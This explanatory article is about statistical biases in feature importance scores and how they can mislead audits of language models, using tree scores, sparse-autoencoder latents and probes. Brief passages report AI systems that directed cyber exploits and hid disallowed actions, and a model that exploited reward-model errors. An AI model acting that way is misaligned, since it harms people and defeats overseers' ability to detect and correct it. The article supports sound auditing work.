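# Systematic biases in feature importance scores and how they can mislead alignment audits

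## What is a feature importance score, and how do alignment auditors use one?

A feature importance score is a number that measures how much a model's output or accuracy depends on one variable or component. Statisticians use these scores to rank the inputs of a predictive model, for example to find which of forty blood markers matters most for a diagnosis. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count the built-in score of random forests, a prediction method from 2001, among the field's milestones. Recently, researchers have begun to compute similar scores for the parts of large language models, partly to find out why a model misbehaves. Statisticians have learned that several common scores favour some variables for reasons unrelated to the variables' role in the model. It is less clear how much this problem affects the newer uses.

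Suppose a company trains a chatbot further on inaccurate health advice, and the chatbot starts giving cruel or dishonest answers to questions unrelated to health. An auditor runs a tool that compares the bad answers with good ones and lists a hundred internal features, ranked by how much each seems to have contributed to the bad answers. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a case like this at OpenAI. The words most closely tied to the top two features were "outrage" and "murdering"; "fraudulent" came fourth and "alarm" eighth. In a week, an auditor can properly study perhaps five of the hundred features. The "outrage" feature may rank first because it drives the bad answers, or because of something in the way the tool computes its scores. The auditor can't tell which from the word alone, since an ominous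 word can belong to a feature that has little effect on the answers.

### Scores for the inputs of a model

The best-known score that works by disturbing a model's inputs is permutation importance, the rise in a fitted model's error when an analyst shuffles one variable's values across cases. The analyst measures the model's average loss (a number for how wrong its predictions are), shuffles the variable, and measures the loss again. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for the statistical language R, define it as the difference between the two average losses. For $n$ cases that comes to

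$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i^{*})\big) - \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $I_j$ is the importance of variable $j$, $y_i$ is the true outcome of case $i$, $x_i$ is its values on all the variables, $x_i^{*}$ is the same values after variable $j$ is shuffled, $f$ is the fitted model, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single case. The importance is the loss after shuffling minus the loss before, using the same fitted model for both.

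Four loan applicants make an example small enough to compute by hand.

| Application number | Missed a payment before | Paid a late fee before | Day of application | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | weekday | yes |
| 2 | no | no | weekday | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | weekend | yes |
| 4 | no | no | weekend | no |

A model that predicts default for anyone who has missed a payment is right about all four applicants, so its loss, the share of wrong predictions, is 0. Shuffling the "missed a payment" column assigns its two yeses to one of six equally likely pairs of applicants. The loss stays at 0 if they land on the original pair and rises to 1 if they land on the two people who repaid. Each of the other four pairs makes two of the four predictions wrong, for a loss of 0.5. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.5, which is the permutation importance of a missed payment in this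 model. Every other column scores 0 because the model doesn't use it.

Impurity importance applies to decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and to random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. A variable's score is the total reduction in class mixing from all the questions that use it. The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group (putting the first back before the second) have different outcomes. It is 0.5 when half the group defaulted and 0 when everyone or no one did. "Did the applicant miss a payment?" takes the four applicants from 0.5 to 0, so the variable scores 0.5, which matches its permutation score only by coincidence. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) calls the same score "Gini importance". Once the tree is built, the score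 takes almost no extra computation because it needs no shuffling and no new cases.

### Scores for the inside of a network

An auditor usually wants to know how a language model gets from its input text to its output text. To find out, the auditor starts with the model's activations, which are the numerical values of its internal units or directions on a given input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that activations carry rich information about a model's computations but are opaque to a human reader, who sees only long lists of numbers.

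A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that humans can often interpret one. The SAE in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* has two million latents for a single middle layer of GPT-4o. Researchers label latents by having software describe each one from the passages on which it is most active, then testing whether the description predicts its activation on other passages. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) outlines this procedure. A good label is not evidence that a latent is important, because a latent can have an accurate description and no effect on the answer. Many papers also call latents "features", the word statisticians use for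 input variables, so a "feature ranking" can be a ranking of either.

A probe is a simple model that predicts a label from activations. In its April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a probe for whether the model recognises a test. Researchers averaged the activations over prompts that framed a situation as a test and over prompts that described the situation without that framing, then subtracted one average from the other. The company called the result "somewhat noisy". Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. SAEs also need a learned dictionary and probes need labelled examples, which is one reason Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested a network's individual neurons as an alternative.

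Ablation applies the logic of permutation importance to a model's internal components. The researcher replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, often its average over many prompts, and measures the change in output. When the researcher is studying one bad answer, the natural loss is how improbable that answer is under the model. As with permutation importance, the score is the loss after the intervention minus the loss before, so a large positive score means the answer becomes much less likely without the component.

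This takes a separate run of the network for each latent, which is too slow for two million of them. Attribution estimates the same quantity from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the activations. In the version that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use, the score of latent $i$ at one position in the prompt is

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a$ is the network's activation at that position, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the latent's direction and $g$ the gradient. Say the activation along the latent's direction is 3, its average is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. Setting the latent back to its average removes two units, so the estimated rise in loss is 0.4. The estimate is decent only if the slope stays roughly constant between 1 and 3. If the curve flattens out on the way, the true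 change can be quite different. To get a ranking like the one that begins with "outrage", the tool averages these scores over the prompt, subtracts the scores for a good answer to the same prompt, and averages the differences over many pairs of answers.

### Noise, bias and the wrong question

The loan table shows how a ranking can mislead because of noise, the part of a score that changes from run to run and averages out. An analyst who shuffles the missed-payment column only once has a one in six chance of getting a score of 0, and would then conclude that the model ignores the only variable it uses. Burk and colleagues therefore advise averaging over several shuffles. Rankings of latents are also noisy, partly because they depend on the choice of prompts. The "outrage" list came from 35 pairs of answers, and another 35 would presumably have reordered it somewhat. Molnar and colleagues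 complained in 2020 that many importance methods gave no measure of uncertainty.

Bias is a systematic gap between a score and its estimand, the exact quantity the analyst wants the score to estimate. It does not average out. Suppose the estimand is how much a variable helps to predict default among new applicants, and that neither the application number nor the day of application has anything to do with default. Both should score zero, but a tree can cut the application numbers in three places and the days in only one. In the table, the best cut on application number separates applicant 1 from the rest and reduces impurity by 0.17, while the cut on day reduces it by 0. Over all six ways the two defaults could fall among the four applicants, the average reduction is 0.28 for the application number and 0.17 for the day. More repetitions would estimate these averages more precisely but would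 not bring them closer to zero.

Strobl and colleagues found both problems in one simulation. They generated 120 cases with five predictors, none of them related to the outcome, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average impurity importance was much higher for the continuous predictor and those with many categories, which is bias. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for every predictor, as it should, but in the usual random forest software its spread was widest for the predictor with twenty categories. An unbiased score can therefore still produce a misleading list, because the variables with the noisiest scores tend to land at the top and bottom when the results of a single run are sorted.

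A score free of noise and bias can still mislead if it measures something other than what the analyst wants to know. We call this a mismatched estimand. Missed payments score 0.5 in the loan model, which is exactly right for that model. A lender might take this as a reason to keep collecting the data, but a new model could use late fees instead and make no more mistakes, because they carry the same information. The loss from dropping missed payments and retraining, called the leave-one-covariate-out score, is therefore zero. Similarly, late fees have a permutation importance of 0 in the original model, although they predict default perfectly on their own.

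*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows the same thing on real data from 731 days of bicycle rentals. Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out both rank temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of the records among the top six variables, but in different orders. Both orders may be correct, because a variable can be informative on its own or informative given what the other variables already reveal (its conditional importance). Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can measure more than one such association. *AICO* (2025) adds that a score generally depends on the data, the prediction task and how the analyst disturbs the variable.

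Burk and colleagues distinguish a variable's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm that produced the model, and to the process in the world that generated the data. Scientists mostly care about the last of these, but an auditor is investigating a particular model, so some of the statisticians' warnings matter less in an audit. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, two variables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, the target is unrelated to either, and the model predicts $X_1 - X_2$. Every real prediction is 0 and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error to 3, so $X_1$ has an importance of 2 despite being unrelated to the target. That score would mislead a scientist who wants to learn about the target, but it is accurate for an auditor because the model's formula does contain $X_1$. However, this affects the model's predictions only on inputs that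 never occur.

Whether a gap is a bias or a mismatch depends on the estimand, and people who call a score "biased" often haven't stated which estimand they have in mind. The distinction matters because more runs reduce noise and a corrected procedure addresses bias, but a mismatch requires the auditor to pick another score or make a different claim.

### Two meanings of "scale"

The word "scale" appears often in the statistical literature on bias, and it has two senses that are easy to confuse. Strobl and colleagues warn about predictors that vary in their "scale of measurement", meaning the type of variable, which can be categorical, like a blood group, or continuous, like a temperature. The other sense is the size of the numbers. Converting an income from euros to cents multiplies the number by a hundred but doesn't change the type of variable.

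A variable's scale and its type can each bias importance scores, but in different kinds of model. A decision tree finds the same splits whether incomes are in euros or cents, so impurity importance doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the type of variable and the number of distinct values (the cardinality). In a neural network, scale tends to matter more than type, because activations are all continuous numbers but some run into the hundreds while others stay below one. A ranking by raw change in activation will favour the large ones.

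### Where scores enter an alignment audit

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any search for hidden or unintended behaviours. Auditors question the model, look at its activations and, if they have access, read its training data. This work is no longer only a practice exercise. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need at Anthropic for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis, after AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

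Auditors first use importance scores to decide which features to examine. Anthropic describes the basic plan as finding the SAE features that are active while the model behaves oddly and checking whether any correspond to suspicious concepts. There are usually far too many to read, so software ranks them and keeps only the top ones. For instance, one tool in AuditBench extracts the top 50 latents at each position in the text.

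Auditors also use scores to choose which components to test causally. The usual test is steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the network's activations, or subtract it, and see how behaviour changes. Anthropic describes a model that added chocolate to an omelette recipe. The model had learned that reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, give high marks to recipes with chocolate. While it wrote the recipe, the active latents included some for reward models' errors as well as the expected ones for cooking. Switching the reward-model latents on and off showed that they were causally responsible for the chocolate. A high rank alone could not have supported that conclusion, and Burk and colleagues likewise warn that an ordinary variable's importance for prediction does not imply a causal effect.

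Steering takes a lot of work, however, because researchers have to generate and grade many answers for each latent. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the top hundred latents on each of their lists, out of a dictionary of about two million. Steering exposes a latent that ranks too high, because turning it up or down changes little, but it can't catch one that ranks too low to be tested. How serious this is depends on how well the ranking tracks causal effects. One common ranking, by how much a latent's activation shifts during training, may track them poorly. In its work on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it difficult to identify any clear correlation between this shift over the later stages of training and the effect of steering with the latent.

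## Why do variables with many possible values look more important than they are?

Statisticians understand the bias in impurity importance better than any other bias in feature importance scores. The score favours variables that can take many values, because these give a decision tree more ways to fit chance patterns in its training data. Leo Breiman and colleagues noted this bias in their 1984 book on the standard tree algorithm, as Strobl recounts in *Statistical Issues in Machine Learning* (2008).

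*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) describes a random forest trained to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID has no bearing on survival, yet its impurity importance was sizeable, even when the IDs were randomly shuffled before training. Permutation importance, computed for each tree on passengers it had not trained on, did not show the same error.

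### How a tree picks its splits

The standard algorithm starts with all the training cases in one group, cuts the group in two, then cuts each part again, and so on. At each step it tries every variable and every way of cutting that variable, and keeps the cut that reduces class mixing the most. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Gini impurity of a group is

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with a yes. Cutting $n$ cases into a left part of $n_L$ and a right part of $n_R$ reduces impurity by

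$$\Delta = G - \frac{n_L}{n}\,G_L - \frac{n_R}{n}\,G_R$$

Suppose a cut splits 120 loan applicants, half of whom defaulted, into two groups of 60, with 40 defaulters in one and 20 in the other. Impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.444, so $\Delta$ is 0.056. A variable's score in a tree is the sum of its reductions, each weighted by the share of training cases that reach the split, and its score in the forest is the average over the trees. Because $\Delta$ is never negative, cuts that reduce impurity by chance raise a variable's score, and no other cuts offset them.

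An ordered variable with $k$ values has $k-1$ possible cuts, so a continuous measurement on 120 people usually has 119. If a variable's categories have no order, like blood groups, any subset can go to the left, which makes $2^{k-1}-1$ possible cuts.

### What pure noise scores by chance

Suppose a variable has nothing to do with the outcome. The bias is easiest to work out for a split into $k$ groups, one for each category, which some tree algorithms use. Gini impurity is the probability that two cases drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different outcomes. In a group of $m$ cases, both draws pick the same case with probability $1/m$, and then the outcomes can't differ. Small groups therefore look purer than the population they came from.

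Let $D$ be the chance that two different cases have different outcomes. The expected impurity of a group of $m$ cases is then $D(m-1)/m$. For a noise variable every group is a random handful of the same $n$ cases, so $D$ is the same in all of them, and applying the rule to the whole sample gives $D = Gn/(n-1)$. Weighting each group by its size and adding up leaves an expected impurity of $G(n-k)/(n-1)$ after the split. The expected drop is the difference from $G$:

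$$E[\Delta] = G\,\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

For the day of application in the four-person loan table, this gives $0.5 \times 1/3 \approx 0.17$, the average found earlier. Strobl derives nearly the same formula, but uses the population's impurity instead of the sample's and $n$ instead of $n-1$. With 120 cases and an impurity of 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Unordered categories | Possible two-way cuts | Expected drop from a $k$-way split on noise |
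|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 511 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 524,287 | 0.080 |

So a useless variable with twenty categories appears to remove more impurity than the loan split above, which separated defaulters at a ratio of two to one.

The standard algorithm makes only two-way cuts, where the bias has a different cause. A single cut fixed in advance would have an expected drop of 0.004 however many categories the variable had. But the algorithm keeps the best of all the possible cuts. The twenty-category variable has half a million of them, and a rough normal approximation gives an expected drop of around 0.05 for the best one. Strobl attributes the bias in $k$-way splits to small groups, and the bias towards many categories in two-way splits to the number of cuts tried. The second problem can arise in any search that reports only its best result, including a search over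 many latents.

Small groups can also bias two-way splits when some values are missing. The usual software ignores cases with a missing value when it scores that variable, which leaves fewer cases and a larger expected drop in impurity. In Strobl's simulations, the algorithm chose a noise variable more often when more of its values were missing, even though they were missing completely at random.

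### Why more data and bigger trees do not help

The bias toward variables with many values gets stronger in larger datasets, even though the expected drop and the scores shrink as $n$ grows. Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that when no variable is related to the outcome, the probability that the first split uses a continuous variable rather than a categorical one tends to 1 as the number of cases increases. This happens because every new case adds a possible cut to the continuous variable, while the number of cuts on the categorical variable stays the same.

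Their second result concerns variables that do matter. Let the outcome be the sum of a continuous variable, a two-valued variable and random noise, all three with the same variance. The two variables contribute equally, but in fully grown trees the continuous variable's share of the importance tends to two thirds and the two-valued variable's to one third. Once a branch has split on the two-valued variable, it cannot split on it again. The algorithm can keep splitting on the continuous variable until it has fitted all the noise, which raises that variable's importance score.

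Deep trees make this worse. If every variable is noise and the tree grows until each final group contains only one outcome, the importances add up to the entire impurity of the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, showed that the total credit for noise variables is roughly inversely proportional to the minimum group size. They then simulated 1,000 cases with fifty variables, the first with two possible values, the second with three, and so on up to 51. Only five variables affected the outcome, all of them among the ten with the fewest values. They scored each ranking by the chance that a relevant variable outranks an irrelevant one, so a random ranking would score 0.5. Impurity importance scored 0.12 with fully grown trees, meaning that irrelevant variables usually outranked relevant ones. Simply requiring at least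 100 cases in each final group raised the score to 0.63, which is still poor.

### The simulation of 2007

Strobl and colleagues exposed the bias using five noise predictors, one continuous and four with two, four, ten and twenty unordered categories. In a second set of 1,000 runs, they made the two-category predictor informative. In the strongest version, the probability of a yes was 30 percent in one category and 70 percent in the other. Even then, the predictor's average impurity importance was only slightly higher than when it had been noise, and the continuous and many-category predictors scored above it.

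Permutation importance did better on average, giving the informative predictor the highest mean score, but the scores of the predictors with ten and twenty categories varied so much that either could come first in a single run. This is again due to how the algorithm chooses splits. It picks many-category variables more often and nearer the top of the tree, where a split affects more cases, so shuffling such a variable changes more predictions, some for the better and some for the worse. An analyst who fits one forest sees only one draw from this distribution of scores. Repeating the shuffle on the same forest doesn't solve the problem, because the forest has already fitted chance patterns in one training set.

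Strobl and colleagues found that bootstrap sampling is a separate source of bias. The usual software trains each tree on a random sample as large as the original data, putting each case back before picking the next. Some cases therefore appear two or three times, and about 37 percent don't appear at all. Any dataset contains small chance associations, and this resampling adds more random variation. For a noise variable, the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of association between categories, is on average about twice as large in such a sample as it should be. By the same large-sample calculation, a test that should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time does so about 17 percent of the time for a variable with two categories and 72 percent for one with twenty.

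Collecting more data doesn't remove this effect, because the bootstrap sample grows with the dataset. Strobl, Zeileis and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 cases in *Variable Selection Bias in Classification Trees and Ensemble Methods* (2006). Subsampling does remove it. Each tree trains on, say, 63 percent of the cases, and no case appears twice, so the subsample is a smaller random sample from the same population.

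### Choosing the variable before the cut

The remedy that Strobl and colleagues recommend combines subsampling with a different kind of tree, the conditional inference tree, which separates the choice of variable from the search for a cut. Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, describe a version that works by shuffling. At each split, the algorithm measures how strongly each variable is associated with the outcome. It then shuffles the outcomes among the cases in that group $B$ times and measures the association again each time. The variable's p-value is

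$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with an association at least as strong}}{B+1}$$

A variable with twenty categories also shows strong associations after shuffling, so its extra categories no longer give it an advantage. The algorithm chooses the variable with the smallest p-value and only then looks for the best cut within it. It stops splitting if no p-value is small enough after adjusting for the number of variables tested.

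In the 2007 simulation, this greatly improved permutation importance. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the informative predictor ranked first, for four strengths of its effect. Each strength is written as two probabilities of a yes, one for each of the predictor's categories.

| Trees | Sampling | 45 vs 55 | 40 vs 60 | 35 vs 65 | 30 vs 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | bootstrap | 19 | 41 | 70 | 93 |
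| Standard | subsampling | 19 | 40 | 71 | 92 |
| Conditional inference | bootstrap | 32 | 65 | 91 | 99 |
| Conditional inference | subsampling | 37 | 73 | 94 | 99 |

For the weakest effect, the standard forest did no better than picking one of the five predictors at random. Subsampling made almost no difference to standard trees, because the effect of biased split selection is much larger than the bootstrap effect. The new trees also predicted better. For the strongest effect, their error rate with subsampling was 34 percent, compared with 40 percent for the standard forest, which had used some of its splits on noise variables.

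The main drawback is computing time. On a genetics dataset with 876 cases, Strobl and colleagues needed 4.8 seconds instead of 0.2. Milletich and colleagues reduced the time by stopping the shuffling early and trying fewer cuts, with little change in how well the top-ranked variables predicted. But their score still adds up the impurity reductions from the best cuts, so they say only that the method reduces the advantage of variables with many possible values. Their proof of error control covers a single split, not the finished ranking.

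### Scoring on cases the tree has not seen

Impurity importance uses the same cases to choose a cut and to measure how good it is. Each tree in a forest leaves some cases out of its training sample, so an obvious correction is to recompute the impurity reductions on those. Li and colleagues found that this hardly helps. In their fifty-variable simulation, it raised the grade only from 0.12 to 0.18. The reduction still can't be negative on the left-out cases, and small groups of them look too pure for the same reason as before.

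Their own correction looks at the predictions instead. When a case passes through a split, the tree's prediction for it moves from the average outcome of the whole group to the average of the part it lands in. Let $f_j(x_i)$ be the sum of these moves for case $i$ over all splits on variable $j$. The corrected score is

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} f_j(x_i)\,y_i$$

where $O$ is the set of left-out cases and $y_i$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. On the training cases, the same formula gives back ordinary impurity importance, with variance as the measure of mixing (half the Gini impurity for a yes-or-no outcome).

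Suppose a split on a noise variable divides the training data into equal halves, with 60 percent yeses on the left and 40 percent on the right. It moves predictions up by 0.1 on the left and down by 0.1 on the right. In the training data, the average of move times outcome is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.01$. Among new cases, both sides have about 50 percent yeses, so the average is about zero. It can also be negative, so chance errors can cancel across trees. This version scored 0.76 in the simulation. Permutation importance scored 0.49, apparently because the forest predicted so poorly that shuffling even a relevant variable barely changed its accuracy.

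Loecher tried a third option, recomputing the impurity on left-out cases but multiplying it in each group by $m/(m-1)$. This exactly cancels the small-group effect. In a close copy of the same simulation, it raised the grade from 0.28 to 0.66, and a variant that also uses the training cases reached 0.92.

The bias also affects scores other than impurity importance. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reports that the number of possible values also affects scores based on entropy, another measure of mixing. Loecher found the bias in SHAP values, which use a rule from game theory to divide each prediction among the variables. SHAP values also gave the Titanic passenger ID some importance. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) penalises variables whose SHAP importance is unstable. This lowers the scores of noise variables with many values but, according to the paper,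 may not remove all of the bias.

Whether SHAP is wrong about the passenger ID depends on what the score is meant to measure. The ID doesn't help predict survival, but the forest split on it, and the forest's predictions change when the ID changes. Scoring on held-out data is therefore the right correction for claims about which variables help predict the outcome, but it can hide a model's reliance on an irrelevant variable.

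### Giving every variable the same number of cuts

Li and Melikechi propose a much simpler fix, adding a tiny random number to every value of each categorical variable. Categories coded 0 and 1 become values like 0.00003 and 0.99992. The categories stay well apart, but no two cases share a value, so every variable has as many possible cuts as a continuous one. Adding this noise left prediction error essentially unchanged on 51 datasets.

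This work began with a puzzle in medical data. In records of 306 patients with bladder cancer, the stage of the cancer is a well-established predictor of survival, but it has only three levels, and the data also included 424 continuous variables. The median rank of cancer stage was 36 in a standard forest and 1 after the change. A conditional inference forest, which is a more elaborate correction, ranked it at about 40, so it didn't help here.

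The fix did not improve the rankings of XGBoost, a popular method that builds its trees one after another, in the simulations with independent predictors. It also equalises the unearned credit instead of removing it. If all the variables are noise, each still gets a positive score, and nothing in the ranking shows that they are all noise.

Shuffled copies of the variables can provide that hint. An older method, which Loecher traces to Sandri and Zuccolotto (2008), adds such copies to the data and uses their scores to estimate the bias. A copy has as many values as the original but no real link to the outcome. As a test, Li and Melikechi added a copy of each of the 41 variables in a chemistry dataset and ran a selection procedure with a target false discovery rate of 10 percent. The procedure selected about 15 of the copies on average with standard impurity importance and none with the added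 noise.

### Shuffling the labels

In 2010, Altmann and colleagues proposed a correction that keeps each variable's original importance score but compares it with the scores that variable gets by chance. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes the procedure. The analyst fits a forest and records every variable's importance, then shuffles the outcomes across all cases, fits a new forest and records the importances again. Repeating the shuffling many times gives each variable its own null distribution, the range of scores it gets when the outcome is unrelated to the variables. The p-value is the share of that distribution at or above the real score. To save time, the analyst can fit a standard curve, such as a normal distribution, to a modest number of shuffled scores.

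The null-case formula shows why each variable's score needs to be compared with its own null distribution. Suppose a two-category variable and a twenty-category variable both reduce impurity by 0.06 in a split with one group per category, again with 120 cases. A ranking by raw score would place them level. But shuffling would produce a reduction at least that large about once in 6,000 shuffles for the two-category variable, and about three times in four for the twenty-category one.

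Label shuffling works for any score that an analyst can recompute, including impurity importance. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data*, for instance, applies a modified version to impurity importance to search for signs of hepatitis C in blood serum. But every shuffle requires a new forest, and a small p-value shows only that a score is higher than chance would produce, not that the variable matters much. The test is also likely to miss some weak but genuine variables, because no variable is informative in the shuffled forests and noise variables can therefore score higher there than in the real forest.

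Shuffling the outcomes instead of the variables keeps the correlations among the variables intact. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* explains that this tests whether the outcome is independent of all the variables together. A variable that is merely correlated with a real cause can still look important, because shuffling the outcomes corrects for how many values a variable can take but not for its correlation with other variables.

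## How many of the features found in a network are products of the search?

A decision tree favours variables with many values because it tries more cuts on them and keeps the best one. Networks have no cuts to choose, so this bias doesn't apply directly to latents. But an auditor who scores thousands of latents and reads only the top of the list is also keeping the best of many tries, so some latents can rank highly by chance.

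Suppose an auditor tests 20,000 latents for an association with dishonest answers, and none of them has one. A test at the 5 percent level flags about one unrelated latent in twenty, so the auditor should expect about 1,000 false hits. If the latents are independent, the highest correlation with the dishonesty label will typically be about 0.4 in a sample of 100 answers and about 0.13 in a sample of 1,000. Each latent's score is unbiased, because it averages zero over repeated samples, but the highest score is too high in nearly every sample.

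The closest parallel to the cardinality problem arises when an auditor compares groups of different sizes. If two SAEs have 4,000 and 65,000 latents, all of them noise, the best latent will be about 3.8 standard errors from zero in the smaller SAE and 4.5 in the larger, so the larger one seems to contain a better feature. Trying more probe settings also raises the chance of a false positive. Twelve layers with five settings each make 60 probes, and if they were independent, at least one would pass a 5 percent test by luck 95 percent of the time. Probes on neighbouring layers overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5 percent.

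An auditor can also search over time by adding prompts until a result looks convincing. Checking after each of five equal batches raises a 5 percent false alarm rate to about 14 percent. For experiments on a network's components, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions they tested.

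*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise in which researchers set all the weights of BERT, an older language model, to random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several of the correlations were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences left out of its training.

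Correcting for the number of tests removes individually weak correlations that arise by chance. Probe accuracy can be harder to dismiss because it isn't always due to chance. A network with random weights still produces different activations for "terrible" and "wonderful", so a probe trained on reviews can learn to tell the two words apart even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

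The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample or random seed, or the researcher ignored the number of tests | More data, error bars, multiple-comparison corrections |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network badly | Measuring the remaining error |
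| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More varied interventions, or fewer permitted explanations |
| Mismatched claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Comparison with a random network or another suitable control |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatched claim. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem, because better error bars can't show which of several equally well-fitting explanations is correct.

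### Comparing a network with random ones

A researcher can find out what training added by applying the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights. The researcher then calculates a p-value with the formula that conditional inference trees use, substituting random networks for shuffled outcomes. The p-value is small when few random networks score as high as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

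In a larger sentiment experiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks. A third experiment used probes on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the random layers still explained 38 percent. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better.

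Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the problem in these experiments, because the link between the words and the labels is real. But a random network isn't the right comparison for every claim. Layers that do no better than a random network may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, most of it already present in the words. An auditor may care about a latent for the word "bomb" even if a random network has one too, because the trained model may act on it. The comparison suits the claim that a model has learned to recognise tests, but it matters much less for the claim that a certain activation predicts bad answers.

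SAEs find readable latents in random networks as well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, they scored how accurately automatic labels described 100 latents. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks, although the gap was wider in the smaller models. The scores fell to about chance only when they replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

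One simple measure, the range of words a latent responds to, did separate trained networks from random ones. Latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues' result means that an accurate label is weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the network learned. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained network.

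*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. SAEs with a component fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The other parts of these SAEs could still be trained, so the result is stronger evidence against the metrics than against the latents. The paper also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features occurred more often than others, as in real networks, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, even though they explained 71 percent of the variation in the activations.

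### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to learn the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

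They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with labeling parts of speech as the real task. The figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

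The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the largest can memorise almost anything. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both tasks.

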